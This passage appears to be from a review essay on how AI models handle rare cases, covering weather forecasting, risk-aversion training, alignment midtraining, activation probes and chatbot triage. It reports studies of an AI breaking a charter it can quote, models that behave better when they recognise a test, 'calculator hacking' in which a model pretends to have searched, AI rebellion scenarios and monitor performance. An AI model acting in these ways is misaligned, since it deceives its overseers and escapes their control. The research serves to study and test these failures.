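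Zhang and colleagues anticipated some of this. They repeated the comparison on events that the forecasts, rather than the observations, placed beyond the record, and HRES still did better. But the result also depends on the score. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), HRES predicts records much more often than AI models do, which helps it on scores that count only the extremes that occurred. AI models generally do better on scores that penalise false alarms more than misses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to every model's forecasts and found that two AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative about extremes in most settings. Forecasters can correct forecasts that rise too slowly with the severity of the weather. Correction would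 help much less if the forecasts stopped rising at all, as those for strong cyclones nearly did in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

Newer AI models avoid the problem with averages by producing an *ensemble*, a set of different forecasts that together show how likely each outcome is. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of these models with IFS-ENS, the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, on weather over land in 2022. They scored all cases, so both missed records and false alarms counted. The AI ensembles did better on heat and cold records at almost every lead time. As events went further beyond the record, the AI ensembles' advantage grew for heat, partly because IFS-ENS predicted too many extreme records, but shrank for wind. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) also found that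 AI ensembles forecast heat records better in every region and at every lead time they tested, and confirmed this with weather station measurements.

These results are compatible with the cyclone experiment, because a local record is usually less novel. A temperature of 38 degrees may be unheard of in one town and ordinary in another, so the training data can include many similarly hot days elsewhere, just as it included strong storms from other oceans. Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, the subject of *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, may be an example. GraphCast predicted it well, and Zhang and colleagues say the model may have learned from similar events in other regions.

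### Where a storm goes and how strong it gets

Recent AI ensembles are very good at predicting where a cyclone will go. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 178 storms. The best, FGN, gave a higher probability than IFS-ENS to the storm's actual positions in about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025. The paper left out 12 others from that year because too few forecasts contained the storm. FGN was also better at locating the strongest winds within a storm, but it still underestimated their strength.

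In storms, stronger winds go with lower pressure. FGN also reproduced this relationship once the researchers had adjusted for its errors in wind and pressure separately. It had therefore learned how the two are related, even though its storms were too weak.

Some of this weakness may come from the training data. FGN's developers first trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. They then fine-tuned it on operational data with stronger winds, but its storms stayed close in strength to those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that pretraining may still be influencing the model, although they had no version without fine-tuning to compare on the same storms.

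A model seems able to learn how strong storms get if its training data records their strength accurately. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on both global weather data and a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were as accurate as those leading operational models made a day or more later. Neither study removed strong storms from training, so they don't show whether a model can predict a storm stronger than any it has trained on.

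Models are also limited in how well they predict a storm's path. In *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared Pangu-Weather, another AI model, with the European Centre's physics-based model on 104 typhoons.

| Path | Number of typhoons | Pangu-Weather's average error, compared with the physics-based model |
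|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83 | 13.5% smaller |
| Sudden turn | 14 | 9.4% larger |
| Loop | 7 | 32.9% smaller |

Rarity alone can't explain this, because Pangu-Weather had its biggest advantage on loops, the rarest paths, though that result comes from only seven storms. Xu and colleagues explain the sudden turns differently: when the large-scale winds are weak, a storm's path depends more on its inner structure, which AI models reproduce poorly.

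### Raising the stakes of a gamble

Similarly, developers can let an AI agent practise decisions about small sums, but they can't safely test it by giving it a real chance to seize vast resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be cautious about resources such as money. If such a system had bad goals, it would prefer a likely but modest payment for cooperating to a small chance of gaining a fortune by rebelling. The plan works only if caution learned from small gambles carries over to enormous ones.

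Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The intended behaviour is that of an agent that values $x$ dollars at

$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. For this agent, a coin flip for \$100 is worth the same as about \$38 for certain. It should therefore take a sure \$40 over the coin flip, but not a sure \$5.

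The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to \$100, then tested it on gambles with prizes of up to astronomical amounts of resources. In the tests, a safe option that stood for cooperating with humans offered a higher chance of a smaller prize, and a risky option that stood for rebelling offered a lower chance of a far larger one. Before training, the model chose the safe option about 2% of the time. Fine-tuning on worked answers raised this to about 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and steering the model's activations raised it to 39%. Four other models showed similar effects. All the gambles were hypothetical, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do with real resources.

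It may seem odd that caution could carry over across 98 orders of magnitude when FourCastNet couldn't get from a Category 2 storm to a Category 5. But large prizes make the choice simpler. If a gamble pays $X$ dollars with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, its value to the cautious agent is

$$-(1-p) - p\,e^{-0.01X}$$

The last term is already tiny when $X$ is \$1,000, so between two large prizes the agent should pick the more likely one. The model only has to keep doing this as the prizes grow, whereas a weather model has to produce a number outside the range it learned from.

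Choosing safely 70% of the time is a big improvement, but it still leaves a failure rate of 30%, down from 98%. If an AI system faced ten such choices and failed independently on each, it would get through all ten safely about 3% of the time. To have a 99% chance of getting through 100 choices, it would need a failure rate of about 0.01%, which is 3,000 times lower than 30%. But failures may not be independent. The model might always handle seven kinds of situation out of ten and never handle the other three, and then a long record of safe choices in the seven would not be evidence that it was safe in the others.

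How much the remaining 30% matters also depends on the other safeguards. If they already stopped 99% of attempts to rebel, adding an independent one that worked 70% of the time would cut the share that get through from 1% to 0.3%, which is well worth having. A safeguard that worked 70% of the time would be far too unreliable as the only protection against a catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect isn't yet consistent enough for a reliable failsafe.

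Changing how a question is asked can weaken the trained behavior more than changing the stakes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the earlier training on four newer models, then changed the format of the decisions, for example by hiding the gamble inside a larger piece of work, replacing the probabilities with words such as "likely", or asking the model to act through a software tool. On four tests of this kind, the two Qwen models trained on menus of gambles made the right choice only 46% to 57% of the time. When asked to divide a budget freely, models with this training often returned to the answer format they had learned and put the whole budget on the gamble.

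Dhoot and colleagues also tried teaching caution as a character trait. They wrote statements such as "I am risk-averse" and used open-ended decisions, without menus, to train the models to behave as if these statements were always in their instructions. On the same four tests, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time. These were the best of twelve versions, so the comparison overstates how well the method works. In the two Gemma models, training on menus worked as well or better.

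It was easier to make the models more cautious than to make them cautious by the right amount. The larger Gemma model trained this way was too cautious on every gamble designed to test how much risk it would accept. A chatbot with the same problem would take danger seriously but send every user with a headache to hospital. The training also unintentionally increased all four models' preference for immediate rewards.

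### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Describing a trait or rule is an attractive way to prepare models for rare dangers because developers can describe far more situations than they can demonstrate. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested the limits of this approach in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, whose rules don't depend on cost, or choose the cheapest crews. Because the world is fictional, the models couldn't have learned its rules anywhere else.

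The researchers trained models on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned them on worked examples of assignments. The charter had seven rules, but the examples demonstrated only five. Control models got the same examples after training on unrelated documents. All the models, including the controls, learned to follow the five demonstrated rules, so the examples alone were enough to teach those rules. The table shows how often two of the models followed the other two rules.

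| Model | Unrelated documents | Documents about the charter |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 26% | 37% |

The documents helped, but even the better model broke the two undemonstrated rules almost half the time. Some of the benefit came from demonstrations in the documents, many of which showed an AI clerk applying these rules. When Baines and colleagues replaced those documents with ones that only described the rules, the benefit shrank in both models.

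A second test used an invented version of Python with eight unusual rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. The training documents described all eight rules, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only four. The models got better at following those four, but followed the other four less often than before fine-tuning. Practising only some of the rules apparently taught the models that the others didn't matter.

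### How two per cent of the examples changed the choice

A third test was about motives rather than rules. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on 8,192 assignments in which the crew that the charter required was also the cheapest, so either following the charter or saving money could explain the choice. On test cases where the two motives led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, as the documents had taught it. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones in which the clerk broke the charter to save money, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

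The 164 examples could have this effect because they all favoured the same motive, while the other 98% of the fine-tuning examples gave no information about which motive was right. The effect also appeared with another motive. When a model had learned from documents to minimise cost, the same number of opposing examples cut how often it chose the cheapest option from 92% to 46%.

Ordinary conversations about health could have the same effect. Most headaches are harmless, so a model that reassures by default and one that first checks for danger would usually give similar advice. If a small share of the training answers reassured someone who was in danger, those answers could teach the model to reassure without checking. Developers would need to find and correct them, and a check of average quality would probably miss them.

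Asking the model about its values wouldn't reveal the change either, because in conversation the two versions of GLM-4.5-Air showed similar knowledge of the charter and similar support for it. The effect of the documents also depended on the type of further training. In a Gemma 4 model, they raised the rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew.

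Baines and colleagues based their methods on published work and expect that the leading AI companies have more effective, undisclosed ones. They also ran most of their experiments only once per setting, in a much simpler world than the one AI systems work in. Their results are less encouraging than those of Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. They are closer to the results in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* According to Baines and colleagues, the effects in that study tended to disappear when models were trained to reason and brought no clear improvement in more realistic tests. Alignment pretraining did work on new scenarios, but this doesn't contradict those findings because the scenarios closely resembled the ones in its documents.

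### Familiar structure and unfamiliar size

In all three areas, models did best when a new case had the same structure as cases they had trained on. A typhoon in the Pacific develops much like a hurricane in the Atlantic, and a choice between two huge prizes resembles a choice between two small ones. Models did worse when they had to judge a size or degree outside the range of their training data, or apply an arbitrary rule that the data described but never demonstrated.

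If language models behave similarly in emergencies, a model that has learned about food poisoning might recognise that when a whole family gets headaches at the same time, the headaches probably share a cause, as they would if the family were all sick after dinner. It could still misjudge the urgency if the cases it learned from never needed more than a doctor's appointment. It might also know that nobody should touch a light switch in a house that smells of gas, but still tell a user to turn on the light and look for the leak if no training example had applied that rule.

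Language models may do better than this comparison suggests, because they have been trained on explanations of what makes situations dangerous, while FourCastNet had only measurements. Developers still have the practical problem of predicting which cases a model will treat as similar. A meteorologist could have guessed that training on Atlantic storms would help with Pacific ones, but would have had more trouble guessing that Pangu-Weather would cope with typhoons that loop and struggle with those that turn.

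## Whether models act on a danger they can recognise

Training that carries over to a new kind of emergency still doesn't help the user if the model recognises the danger and then gives its usual advice. A chatbot that tells the family with the newly lit boiler to take painkillers and rest may lack a concept of the danger, or it may have one that doesn't affect its answer, as when a model in Baines and colleagues' experiment quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew.

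A model that lacks the concept of a danger needs more or better training data. If it has the concept but doesn't use it, more descriptions of gas leaks may do little, and developers have to strengthen the link between recognising the danger and responding to it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) draws the same distinction for harmful requests and points out that the two cases can't be distinguished by refusal rates. Researchers have therefore examined models' activations to find out which failure is present.

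### Reading the stakes from activations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) looks for high stakes in general instead of one danger at a time. It defines an interaction as high-stakes if the text indicates that the model's answers or actions could have substantial real-world consequences.

GPT-4o wrote the training data, about 8,000 messages in four languages. It first described pairs of situations, such as a chemical plant that pollutes the sea near a small town and a school composting project that pupils have lost interest in. It then wrote a message for each situation, using the same tone and style for both messages in a pair. Both messages in this example sound anxious, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting distress. GPT-4o also scored the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those that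 scored 4 to 7.

They trained several kinds of probe on layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. The one they used for most experiments learns two directions. For each token $t$ with activations $h_t$, the direction $v$ measures how high the stakes look, and $q$ determines how much that token counts:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}}$$

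The researchers then tested the probe on six datasets that differed a lot from the training data, including medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, and requests for harmful help. GPT-4o labelled these too, and half the examples in each were high-stakes. The probe's average AUROC was about 0.92. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes message scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier based on word frequencies did much worse, which suggests that the probe had learned more than a list of alarming words.

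The probe did about as well as a separate language model with 8 to 12 billion parameters used as a monitor. It needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. The comparison assumes that Llama-3.3-70B is already answering the user, so obtaining its activations takes no extra computation. Asking Llama-3.3-70B itself to classify the messages worked better. McKenzie and colleagues report its AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another.

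When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of low-stakes messages, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Neither is good enough to work alone, especially since high-stakes messages are far rarer in real use than in these tests. They suggest using the probe as a first filter because it takes little compute. In one combination, sending a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor only the 40% of messages that the probe was least sure about worked as well as sending it everything. The probe also improved when they added just 32 examples from the setting where it would be used.

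The probe still made some crude mistakes. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". In another message, the word "jammer" scored high for stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", so the whole message scored low. On a mental health dataset, the probe did worse than every language-model monitor, including those with only a billion parameters, and the researchers don't know why.

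High stakes are also a broader category than a particular hidden danger, and easier to detect. A question about investing someone's savings is obviously high-stakes, but the message about the dog that won't get up isn't. GPT-4o might have given that message a middling score, which would have excluded it from both the training and the test data. The experiment is good evidence that a large model represents how serious a topic is, but weaker evidence that it represents dangers the user hasn't noticed.

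### From reading a signal to changing it

A successful probe shows that information is present in the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe may even combine features that the model never combines. If the activations separately encode headaches, several people and heating that has just come on, a probe can learn to combine the three and flag the message, even if no later layer of the model does.

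To test use, researchers can steer the model along a direction, or remove that direction from its activations, and see whether the answer changes. If $v$ has length one and stands for danger, the two changes are:

$$h' = h + \alpha v \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

If removing the direction makes a model miss a gas leak it used to catch, the model was probably relying on that direction. If adding the direction makes the model catch a leak it had missed, its later layers can respond to the signal, though perhaps only at a strength that never occurs naturally. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the researchers may have found the wrong direction or later layers may have restored the signal from another copy.

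Changing a model's features can also have side effects. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) suppressed and amplified features associated with safe and harmful answers in three models and eight languages. This changed how often the models gave harmful answers, but it sometimes also changed the language they answered in. A different answer is therefore good evidence that a model uses a feature only if changing a random direction doesn't have the same effect and the model otherwise works normally.

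Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried several such changes on a medical task. They gave two models 400 cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or a severe allergic reaction. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated the hazards from the harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's own answers flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). The researchers call this a 53-percentage-point gap between knowledge and action.

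That figure is probably much too high. An AUROC and a detection rate measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't mean much. The detection rate came from a keyword search for answers that flagged a hazard, which missed many answers that recommended urgent action in the third person. A better search raised the rate to 73%. The probe also had an unintended clue. A physician had written half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. A probe that detected only which half a case came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

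The table shows what happened when Basu and colleagues changed the activations. The first two rows are for Steerling-8B, a model designed to pass its computation through named medical concepts, and the others are for Qwen.

| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switching off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
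| Setting 20 hazard features from a sparse autoencoder to a high level | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding the "caught minus missed" direction at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding the same kind of direction at layer 23, more strongly | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

In Steerling, random changes did as much as targeted ones, so the corrections probably came from general disturbance. The autoencoder's features had no effect. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated, but they trained the autoencoder on only about 63,000 activations from the same 400 cases, so its features may have been poor.

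The last two rows are more informative. The researchers took the average activations for hazards that Qwen had caught, subtracted the average for those it had missed, and added the difference. At layer 23 and a strength of 5, this direction corrected ten more cases than it made wrong, while a random direction made six more wrong than it corrected. The direction therefore seems to affect Qwen's answers, but even the strongest version left three quarters of the recorded misses uncorrected.

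Developers may still be able to close the gap between recognising a danger and acting on it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than methods based on their internal features. Basu and colleagues suggest leaving the model unchanged and using the probe as a separate alarm that flags cases for a person to check, which would be useful even if the model never used the information itself.

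### Where the signal fades

In another study of medical cases, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model loses information about urgency. They gave 60 cases to two Gemma models and Qwen3-8B and trained probes on the models' activations to separate emergencies from other cases. On activations from the case description, the probes' AUROC was between 0.95 and 1. On activations from the last token before a multiple-choice answer, it was 0.87 for the smaller Gemma, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53, about chance, for Qwen.

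Qwen made only 15 errors in the 60 multiple-choice cases, so some information about urgency must have reached its answers by a route that the probe missed. The probe read the output of a sparse autoencoder, which had failed to reconstruct about a third of Qwen's activations, and later layers can still attend to the description. The probe's failure therefore does not show that Qwen had lost the information before it answered, and a failed probe can be as misleading as a successful one. When the researchers changed features linked to the answer format in the smaller Gemma model, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed, so they too treat the features as a way to read the model rather than control it.

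Studies of harmful requests also find that recognition and response are partly separate. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* cites work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models represent harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at later tokens. *HARC* (2026) compared the harmfulness and refusal directions across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged most in layers 20 to 28. The paper reports the same structure in five model families.

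Because of this separation, a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply, or refuse a harmless request that merely sounds dangerous. Developers can also train the connection between recognising harm and refusing. But refusing is the wrong response to someone who has taken an overdose. These results don't show whether models have an equivalent direction for giving urgent advice in an emergency, or how closely it follows their representation of danger.

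### Chatbots in an emergency

The 52% failure rate for ChatGPT Health that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). Ramaswamy's team wrote 60 cases, varied each in 16 ways, and asked the chatbot to choose one of four levels of care. In 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

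ChatGPT Health had often named the danger in the cases it got wrong. Of the 33 failures, 28 were about a man with a severe asthma attack. In one answer, the chatbot described his raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then discounted it because he was "still speaking in full sentences". The other failures were about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The chatbot correctly called the condition early or mild but seems to have misjudged its urgency, because it recommended care outside hospital when even a mild case is an emergency.

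By contrast, the chatbot got all 128 responses right for stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that training data may contain too few cases at the extremes of urgency. But strokes are extreme too, and textbooks treat them as emergencies from the first symptom. The chatbot did badly on conditions whose urgency depends on how they are likely to develop. Adding more examples of these conditions, with explanations of why a patient who can still talk may need an ambulance, would help more than adding more emergencies in general.

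However, these failures depend heavily on how the researchers asked for an answer. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google one version of each of the same cases. The table shows how often the models were scored as under-reacting to the four emergency cases.

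| Wording of the case | One-letter choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

When models answered the patient-style messages in free text, every under-reaction was scored as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers read these answers and found that most gave more urgent advice, such as to be seen today and go to an emergency department if a blood test was high, which the scoring had no category for. The physician who checked a sample of the answers also disagreed that the asthma case needed an emergency department, and that case accounts for most of the original 52%.

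The format can also have the opposite effect. On a separate asthma case that the researchers wrote, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and in none of the 25 multiple-choice ones, so its failure in multiple choice can't have come from a missing concept. But the researchers didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which had missed only one of the four emergencies on the versions of the cases they used. Their results cast doubt on the 52% as an estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe.

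*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of breathing problems, found different results. It compared three chatbots on 50 high-risk responses each.

| Chatbot | Recommended too little care | Recognised all the warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 78% |
| Grok 4.1 | 22% | 68% |

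The chatbots that recognised more warning signs also under-reacted less often. Each chatbot gave more answers that missed a warning sign than answers that recommended too little care, so incomplete recognition could explain every under-reaction, but the totals don't show whether the same answers did both. Still, these results fit chatbots with a missing or patchy concept of the danger better than chatbots that have the concept but don't use it.

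In the psychiatric cases that Weilnhammer and colleagues wrote, chatbots often described a severe deterioration and then chose less urgent care. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health was inconsistent in showing its banner with a crisis line's number. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when a 27-year-old wrote of having thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the message also included normal blood results. Ten of 14 such cases never triggered the banner, and it appeared more reliably for someone who had no method in mind than for people who did. When the banner is missing, the user gets no crisis number whatever the cause, but the results are weak evidence about the model's own concepts because the banner may depend on a separate system.

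An instruction may be enough to fix some of these failures without new training, which would mean the model already had the necessary knowledge. Fraile Navarro and colleagues instructed models to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon the patient should be seen. GPT-5.3 Instant then reached 90% accuracy over all 60 cases, the highest result in their study, though they ran this test only once.

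### Noticing manipulation

A chatbot may also need to notice when someone is manipulating its user. Suppose a widower asks how to send £5,000 to a friend he met online, and mentions that the friend has asked him not to tell his daughter. A model could represent this as a likely scam and still explain how to make the transfer without warning him.

Manipulation benchmarks often test models as manipulators. *CogManip* (2026) measures how 13 models manipulate simulated people in 1,000 scenarios, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how far a model can change real people's beliefs and choices about policy, money and health. A model that can flatter someone into a bad decision presumably represents something about how flattery works, but these benchmarks don't show whether it would recognise the same tactics in a message from the widower, or warn him.

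There is some indirect evidence on whether models recognise manipulation. McKenzie and colleagues' training data included 362 messages based on situations with manipulation or undue influence, so their probe may respond to some of them. However, it would give only a score for high stakes, which doesn't distinguish a scam from a heart attack. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) finds that when a user tries to manipulate the model itself over several turns, the model's activations separate harmful from harmless content better than they separate refusal from compliance. But a model that recognises harmful content could still miss manipulation, because every sentence from the widower's friend could be harmless.

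Third parties can also influence a model without meaning any harm. Ramaswamy and colleagues added statements from family or friends playing down the patient's symptoms. In borderline cases, the recommended level of care changed in 13.3% of responses with such a statement, compared with 3.3% without one. Only about half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 changed responses with such a statement were still medically acceptable. The effect was therefore modest, but a person who wanted to keep a victim away from a doctor could use the same kind of reassurance.

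A direct test would use pairs of conversations that differ only in whether someone is being manipulated. In one version, the widower's friend asks him to keep the money secret from his daughter, and in the other, the secret is a surprise party for her. Researchers could check whether a probe separates the pair, whether the model names the manipulation when asked, and whether it warns the widower when he asks only about the transfer. If the model passes the first two tests but fails the third, more descriptions of scams probably won't help much.

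### Unfamiliarity as a warning sign

A model that has no concept of a particular danger might still notice that something is unfamiliar and respond with caution. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests part of this ability with 62,411 invented terms and names. The researchers recombined pieces of real ones into plausible ones such as "levamisole dermatitis", and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens. A good answer says that the term doesn't seem to exist or that the model doesn't know it, which the researchers call abstaining.

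Models were much less likely to treat an invented term as real when asked directly whether it existed than when asked what it meant. The table shows how often five of the 23 models made this mistake.

| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% |
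| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% |

Models can also fail to use what they recognise about a term. A model can deny that the term exists, then define it when a question presumes that it does. Greater capability didn't reliably help. The largest Llama and Qwen models invented meanings more often than some smaller ones, and models that reason in writing were often worse than those that don't. Medical training helped one model and hurt another.

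Invented terms matter here because models treat them much like rare ones. Jung and Gonen compared rates of abstaining across 64 combinations of model, type of question and type of concept. The rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those for real concepts that appeared at most 15 times in the text collection, but at only 0.31 with those for common concepts. A general tendency to abstain can't fully explain the higher correlation, because it would affect common concepts too. But the correlation compares overall rates, so it doesn't show that a model will abstain on a particular rare drug it knows nothing about.

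One weakness of abstaining as a fallback is that people in danger usually ask the kind of question that models handle badly. For example, someone who has swallowed an unfamiliar pill asks how many are safe, which presumes that the drug exists. A developer could have the model first check whether it recognises the drug, and the table suggests that this would often work for invented names. But if the drug is real and very rare, the same check could lead the model to tell a poisoned user that the drug doesn't exist.

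Web search helps chatbots abstain when asked about invented terms, because the search finds nothing. Jung and Gonen expect it to help less with rare terms, where a search may return a few results that the model misunderstands, and in languages with less text online. Some hospitals and government agencies can't let a model search the web, for privacy or security reasons.

Abstaining alone isn't always safe. Jung and Gonen checked 64 answers in which models abstained, and 11 contained false or invented claims about something related. Even an honest "I don't know" is a poor answer to someone who has eaten an unidentified mushroom. The model also has to tell them to call a poison centre, so developers need to train models to give that advice as well as to admit uncertainty.

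This kind of fallback would be most useful for dangers with unfamiliar names, such as an obscure drug or a rare plant. It would probably not help the family with the newly lit boiler, because every word in their message is common.

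## Whether success on rare cases can be measured in advance

After training a model to handle emergencies, a developer needs to know whether the training worked, preferably before release. The average loss is a poor guide because it can be low even when the model has big gaps in what it has learned about rare things. An ordinary test isn't much better, since it may not contain any emergencies.

### What a clean test rules out

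Suppose a model fails independently on each trial with probability $p$. It gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. A test without failures therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make such a result less than 5% likely. Setting $(1-p)^n$ to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains possible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below one in a million, evaluators need about three million trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the model fails once, evaluators need about 4.7 million trials in total.

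Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no harm doesn't show that a treatment is harmless. The rule gives an upper limit rather than an estimate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it can make a side effect look more common than it is. For example, a trial of 300 people with no cases gives a limit of 1%, however safe the drug is.

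Only emergency conversations test how a chatbot handles emergencies. If ten conversations in every million are emergencies, three million conversations contain about 30. A model that handles all 30 correctly could still fail in nearly 10% of emergencies. Showing that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 would take 3,000 emergencies, or about 300 million conversations.

Measuring a failure rate takes even more runs than ruling one out. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error a tenth of that size, takes about 10 million runs.

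### When most alarms are false

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so developers usually have another model look for failures. Suppose this detector catches 99% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations, and that one conversation in 10,000 contains a real failure. In a million conversations, it would catch 99 of the 100 real failures and wrongly flag 9,999 other conversations.

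| | Real cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are right, or about 1%. If ten cases in a million were real, about 0.1% of alarms would be right. Catching every real case would barely raise that share, because nearly all the alarms come from cases that aren't real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make about half the alarms right.

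False alarms also distort the measured failure rate. This detector would report a failure rate of 1.00% for a model that never fails and 1.01% for one that fails once in 10,000 cases. A developer could subtract the false alarms, but would need to know their rate to within about a hundredth of a percentage point. People can check the flagged cases by hand, which is much less work than reading everything, but they won't see the failures that the detector missed.

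### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to predict how often a new model will fail is to give it messages that real users have sent. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next answer. Another model then checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations with the new model to see how good their predictions were.

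Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. However, many rates hardly change from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same, but they were better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

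The biggest prediction error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which they may be able to fix.

Replayed conversations also look much less like tests. A detector classified at least 98.9% of the conversations from each traditional test as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users.

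Replaying a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing riskier conversations to replay and then correcting for that choice.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

*Importance sampling* makes this kind of correction. Adversarial searches like Redwood's find failures but not their frequency, because the attackers pick inputs for being difficult. Importance sampling also favours difficult inputs, but keeps track of how strongly it favours each one. If $p(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in normal use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, then

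$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the model fails on } x]\right]$$

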